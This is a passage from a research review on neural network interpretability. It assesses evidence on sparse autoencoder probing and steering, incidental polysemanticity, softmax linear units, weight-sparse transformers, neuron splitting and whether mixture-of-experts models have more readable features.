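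An SAE could also reconstruct most of an activation but lose the part that matters for the answer. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues built a set of directions from how strongly a model's activations affect the words it is likely to produce. They split the vector for a concept into the part that a few of these directions could express, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part for that of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The experiment didn't test whether SAEs lose the small part.

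### Detecting concepts

Another way to judge dictionaries is by whether they help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B. They compared SAE probes, which used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression.

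Latents were expected to help most when data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data, but SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. In most conditions, a method was chosen for each dataset using validation data, to avoid picking winners in hindsight. Adding SAE probes to the options did not improve the test results. Under standard conditions, SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of datasets.

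Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced an earlier study's finding that latents had a small advantage. That study used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token, and once these could also use the whole text, the rate fell to 8.7%.

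A latent for "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English but did not activate on its French translation, so a probe that relied on it failed on French texts. But a latent for ungrammatical text helped expose wrong labels in a standard grammar dataset. Logistic regression also exposed them, but the single latent did better on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because a probe with one input is less able to fit the wrong labels.

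In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful prompts better than SAE probes did, and it gave SAE research a lower priority. These comparisons are good reasons to use a linear probe when you know what you are looking for and have labels. But they measure how well a concept can be decoded, which gives little evidence about whether the network uses a given direction. A probe fitted to labels can beat the network's own direction for a concept by using other information that correlates with the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the true features might give only a mild advantage. The comparisons also don't measure how useful a dictionary is for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

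### Steering

*AxBench* (2025) compares ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. For the supervised methods, a language model wrote example responses with and without the concept. Another model rated each steered answer on fluency, on whether it followed the instruction and on whether it contained the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that fails completely on any of them scores zero. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average scores were 0.894 for prompting the model, 0.543 for a method that learns a single direction along which to edit the activations, 0.239 for the difference between average activations with and without the concept, and 0.165 for SAE latents.

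Latents may have scored low for reasons other than the network not using their directions. The benchmark chose latents by their automatic labels, and a wrong label makes a good latent look useless. For the smaller of the two models tested, the SAE was trained on the version before instruction training, because none was available for the instruction-trained version. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

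In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested the first explanation. They matched latents of Gemma 2 SAEs to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent was a good match if it was active on most posts with the tag and on few without it. They dropped latents with little estimated effect on the output, kept the 50 best pairs and chose a steering strength for each. Steering then came close to the performance of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still performed worse than prompting.

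This is good evidence that some latents control the concepts they are labelled with, and that bad labels partly explain the original comparison's results. It doesn't reverse the ranking for an arbitrary concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen took their test concepts from the dictionary, whereas *AxBench* fixed its concepts in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure also needs labelled data, which removes much of the appeal of an unsupervised method.

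Strong steering can also do damage that a single score doesn't capture. On *AxBench*, models followed instructions less well as the steering got stronger, whichever method was used. In image generators, SAE-based attempts to remove a concept often pushed activations outside their normal range and left visible defects in 43–61% of images. In one of these methods, the latents detected the concept correctly, but changing them was a poor way to remove it. The method did much better when researchers used the latents only to find where the concept appeared and then replaced those parts of the image's representation.

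### Predicting which latent will work

Someone who wants to intervene usually has several latents with similar descriptions to choose from. Choosing one by matching its direction to a known feature isn't safe, because the latent may be inactive when the feature is present, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. In an artificial network, Bal (2026) found 22 features that each had a closely matching latent in a well-trained SAE, but two of those latents were never active when their feature was present. In a degraded SAE, this was true of up to 17.

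Descriptions based on the texts that activate a latent don't help much either. Shi and colleagues describe a preliminary test from May 2026 in which a language model ranked three to five similar latents by how likely each was to steer a prompt as intended. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that most activated each latent. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw which later latents each one influences. The test covered only ten groups of latents, so the scores are rough, but they suggest that knowing when a latent is active often isn't enough to predict what changing it will do.

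## Can a network be trained so that its features come apart?

Researchers usually fit a dictionary to a network that may already have mixed its features. They could instead try to train a network that never mixes them, by giving it more neurons or fewer connections. Adding neurons doesn't guarantee this, even in very small networks, although the last of the four claims about the wider space implies that such a network should be easy to train, because with enough neurons it would give each feature its own.

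### Mixed neurons in a layer with room to spare

Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that a layer can end up with polysemantic neurons even when it has at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ d). They call this incidental polysemanticity. They trained a version of the toy model on inputs with exactly one active feature, at strength 1, and added an L1 penalty on the neurons' activations. The loss is

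$$\sum_i\Big[(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i,w_j\rangle)^2+\lambda\lVert w_i\rVert_1\Big].$$

The three terms reward a direction of full length, penalize positive overlaps and penalize the use of many neurons. At first, each feature has small random weights on all the neurons. If x is the size of one of these weights, and we ignore the overlaps, gradient descent changes it at the rate

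$$4\,(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,x-\lambda .$$

The first part is proportional to x, while the second is the same for every weight. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and the rest shrink to zero. The threshold rises as the direction approaches full length, until only one weight is left, usually the one that started largest.

Two features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the overlap is positive and the penalty pushes one feature off the neuron. If they have opposite signs, the overlap is negative, the ReLU removes it, and nothing in the loss separates the two features. There are about d²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of mixed neurons is about

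$$\frac{d^2}{2}\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac12=\frac{d^2}{4m}.$$

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula, which predicts 64 mixed neurons at the smallest width and four at the largest. With as many neurons as features, about a quarter of the neurons are mixed. For 256 features, the expected number of mixed neurons falls below one only with more than 16,000 neurons.

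Noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the L1 penalty. The assumption that only one feature is active at a time probably matters more. If two features on the same neuron occur together, they cancel out and the network misses both, so separating them reduces the loss, but only slightly if the features are rare and unrelated.

These pairs are in superposition under Shi and colleagues' definition, because their directions overlap and a ReLU readout recovers both. So finding superposition in a layer doesn't show that the layer has too few dimensions for its features.

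### Where extra width goes

Widening the residual stream can't give each feature its own coordinate, because nothing in training pushes features to line up with the coordinates there. Extra width could at most let features have orthogonal directions, and researchers would still have to find those directions.

A wider network may also use its extra dimensions to represent new features. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and the cutoff λ, where κ is the kurtosis. Widening the network lowers λ, so some features that shared dimensions get their own, but some features that the network had dropped start sharing.

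A wider network may not give a larger share of its features their own dimension. If the i-th most important feature has importance 1/i, the network gives 1/λ features their own dimension and represents (κ − 1)/(2λ) features in total. The total is (κ − 1)/2 times the number with their own dimension, and this ratio doesn't depend on λ. For features active with probability p = 0.05, κ is 36, so a network of any width represents 17.5 features for every one that has its own dimension, until it starts to run out of features to learn. Real importances may fall faster or slower than 1/i, but the example shows why building larger models might never remove the overlap.

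### Softmax linear units

If overlapping features lower a network's loss, then preventing the overlap should make the network worse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested this on language models with up to 50 billion parameters. They replaced the activation function in the MLP blocks with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with by far the largest shares going to the largest numbers. Multiplying each number by its share turns a signal on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A signal of the same length spread over four neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter as long. This favors putting each feature on a single neuron.

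With this change alone, a model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. This loss would be expected if the models had been relying on superposition, but many other restrictions would also hurt performance. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size, removed nearly all of the performance loss. The models then performed like ordinary ones between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, and training was less than 1% slower.

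Evaluators rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at the passages where it was most active, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could be chance.

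SoLU shrinks features that are spread over many neurons, but the LayerNorm also scales them up again when no feature with its own neuron is active. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be about something unrelated. The sorting wasn't blinded, but the result fits the idea that some features had moved into weak activations, where evaluators wouldn't see them.

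Elhage and colleagues took the recovery in performance as moderate evidence for superposition, but it is circumstantial. They had first added the LayerNorm to help training, and that may also have contributed to the recovery. They later became more pessimistic about their measure of readability, since a neuron can appear to represent one feature when strongly active and still respond to several at lower activations. Architecture clearly affects how readable neurons look, as the retrained InceptionV1 also suggests, but SoLU may have hidden some of the mixing of features instead of removing it.

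### Transformers with few connections

Another approach is to force most of the weights to be zero, because a neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

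"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" measured disentanglement by the size of the circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. Each circuit was the smallest set of parts found that could do the task while every other part stayed at its average value, and its size was the number of connections between those parts. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

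The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, both single and double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might be able to find the circuit without having the task in mind.

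Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

That prediction is useful evidence, because a small circuit can perform a task without showing how the whole model does it. The search favors circuits that perform the task well, so it could find one that the complete model hardly uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from the model's real computations. The bracket circuit passed a test on the complete model, but the average reduction in circuit size doesn't show that the other circuits would pass one too.

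*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the approach with a different measure, which tests whether a single weight has an explanation that holds across the many circuits it may belong to. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed, a far larger share than in dense models. The tests covered a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M.

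The sparse models still weren't fully disentangled. Concepts were spread over several parts of the network that also did other work, especially in harder tasks, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition within small groups of neurons may be useful to a network, or that their models were too narrow even with thousands of dimensions.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because chips are built to multiply full matrices, so skipping scattered zeros saves little time. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser produces smaller circuits but a higher loss. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and also lowered the loss, which is encouraging for the idea of using a wider space. But the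 researchers couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable models.

That limit still held a year later, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tries to improve efficiency by making the activations sparse instead of the weights, and by imposing a hierarchy on the activations.

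Gao and colleagues also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. If this works more widely, a sparse model could explain one kind of behaviour in a frontier model without matching its general ability.

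### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested more directly whether features interfere because they share neurons. They trained an ordinary network, then replaced each neuron with two or four new ones and divided its input weights among them so that no two shared an input. They removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights unchanged, and continued training.

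In one experiment, networks with 32 on-or-off inputs, divided into eight groups of four, had to detect whether all four inputs in at least one group were on. An ordinary network with eight neurons was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% if each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% if the inputs were divided at random.

Random splits help because they are much more likely to keep one group of inputs together than two. Suppose a coin flip sends each input to one of a neuron's two copies. The probability that all four inputs of a group land on the same copy is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1/8. For all eight inputs of two groups, it is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1/128. With eight original neurons, each group therefore stays whole in one neuron on average, while two groups rarely stay whole on the same copy.

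Kong and colleagues measured disentanglement by the features' capacity, defined earlier, and by the similarity between different neurons' weights. Both measures usually improved, but partly because of how the method works. Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so adding neurons raises the limit. Copies of the same neuron receive different inputs, so their weights start out with zero similarity. The gains in accuracy are better evidence, because extra neurons alone don't seem to explain them. Networks with the same numbers of neurons and nonzero weights but overlapping inputs generally did worse.

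The method also improved image classifiers, in some cases doubling their accuracy. On these classifiers, splits designed to keep related features together did no better than random ones, so the researchers probably hadn't found the real features. The gains shrank as the original networks got wider, as you would expect if interference was the problem, but they lasted longer when the number of image classes grew too. Kong and colleagues tested small classifiers and no transformers, so their results don't yet show that splitting would help a language model. The number of nonzero weights also doesn't fully measure the resources a network needs, because extra neurons produce extra activations, and any increase in speed depends on software that handles sparse weights well.

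### The mixture-of-experts prediction

A network with a separate neuron for every rare feature would use most of its computation on inactive neurons. Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of this waste because most experts are inactive on any one token. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that its results might help explain why these models perform well. If so, the models may need less superposition, and developers, who already use them for efficiency, could get more readable features without extra computation.

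Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. One network was dense, and the others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell toward one as they added experts. Features in different experts don't interfere, because they never share a vector.

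But the dense network had a consistently lower loss, and the gap narrowed only as the number of experts grew. This is probably because an input can contain features that belong to different experts, and the router can't select all of those experts. So in the toy setting, the features overlapped less partly because the mixture-of-experts network represented fewer of them. Chaudhari and colleagues also measured only superposition, so the features within an expert could still be misaligned with its individual neurons.

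In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how well a classifier could detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from a few neurons in each of 12 language models. One neuron was often nearly enough in mixture-of-experts models, while dense models needed more. Detection worked better in OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, than in OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total number of parameters, so total size doesn't explain the difference. Detection also worked better in models that used a smaller share of their experts on each token.

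However, the comparison favours mixtures of experts in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any layer of a dense model, but from any expert in any layer of a mixture, which gives the mixture many more chances of a high score. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent it. They had balanced the examples with and without the concept before this filtering, so the tokens that reached an expert could be unbalanced. If 90% of them contain the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neurons. The study therefore shows that routers and neurons together separate concepts well, but not how much the neurons contribute.

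Routing doesn't explain everything, though. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that different subject areas rely on largely different neurons, even within experts they share. If routing were the whole explanation, an expert's most active neurons would be the same in every area that uses it. The neurons themselves are therefore selective, but this doesn't mean that each has a single meaning.

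Researchers also disagree about whether whole experts have clear functions. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts, and most descriptions correctly identified new examples. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. But *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) found that individual experts respond to unrelated concepts, and that the sequence of experts a token passes through is more informative. In the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon follows different paths depending on whether it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes or marks a type in Python.

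*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) is more sceptical. It found that deeper layers use nearly the same experts for texts with unrelated meanings. It also notes that a router is a linear map, so tokens with similar activation vectors go to similar experts. Understanding what the experts specialize in is therefore at least as hard as understanding those vectors. The router reads the vectors from the residual stream, so dividing the MLP neurons into experts does not by itself separate features that overlap there.
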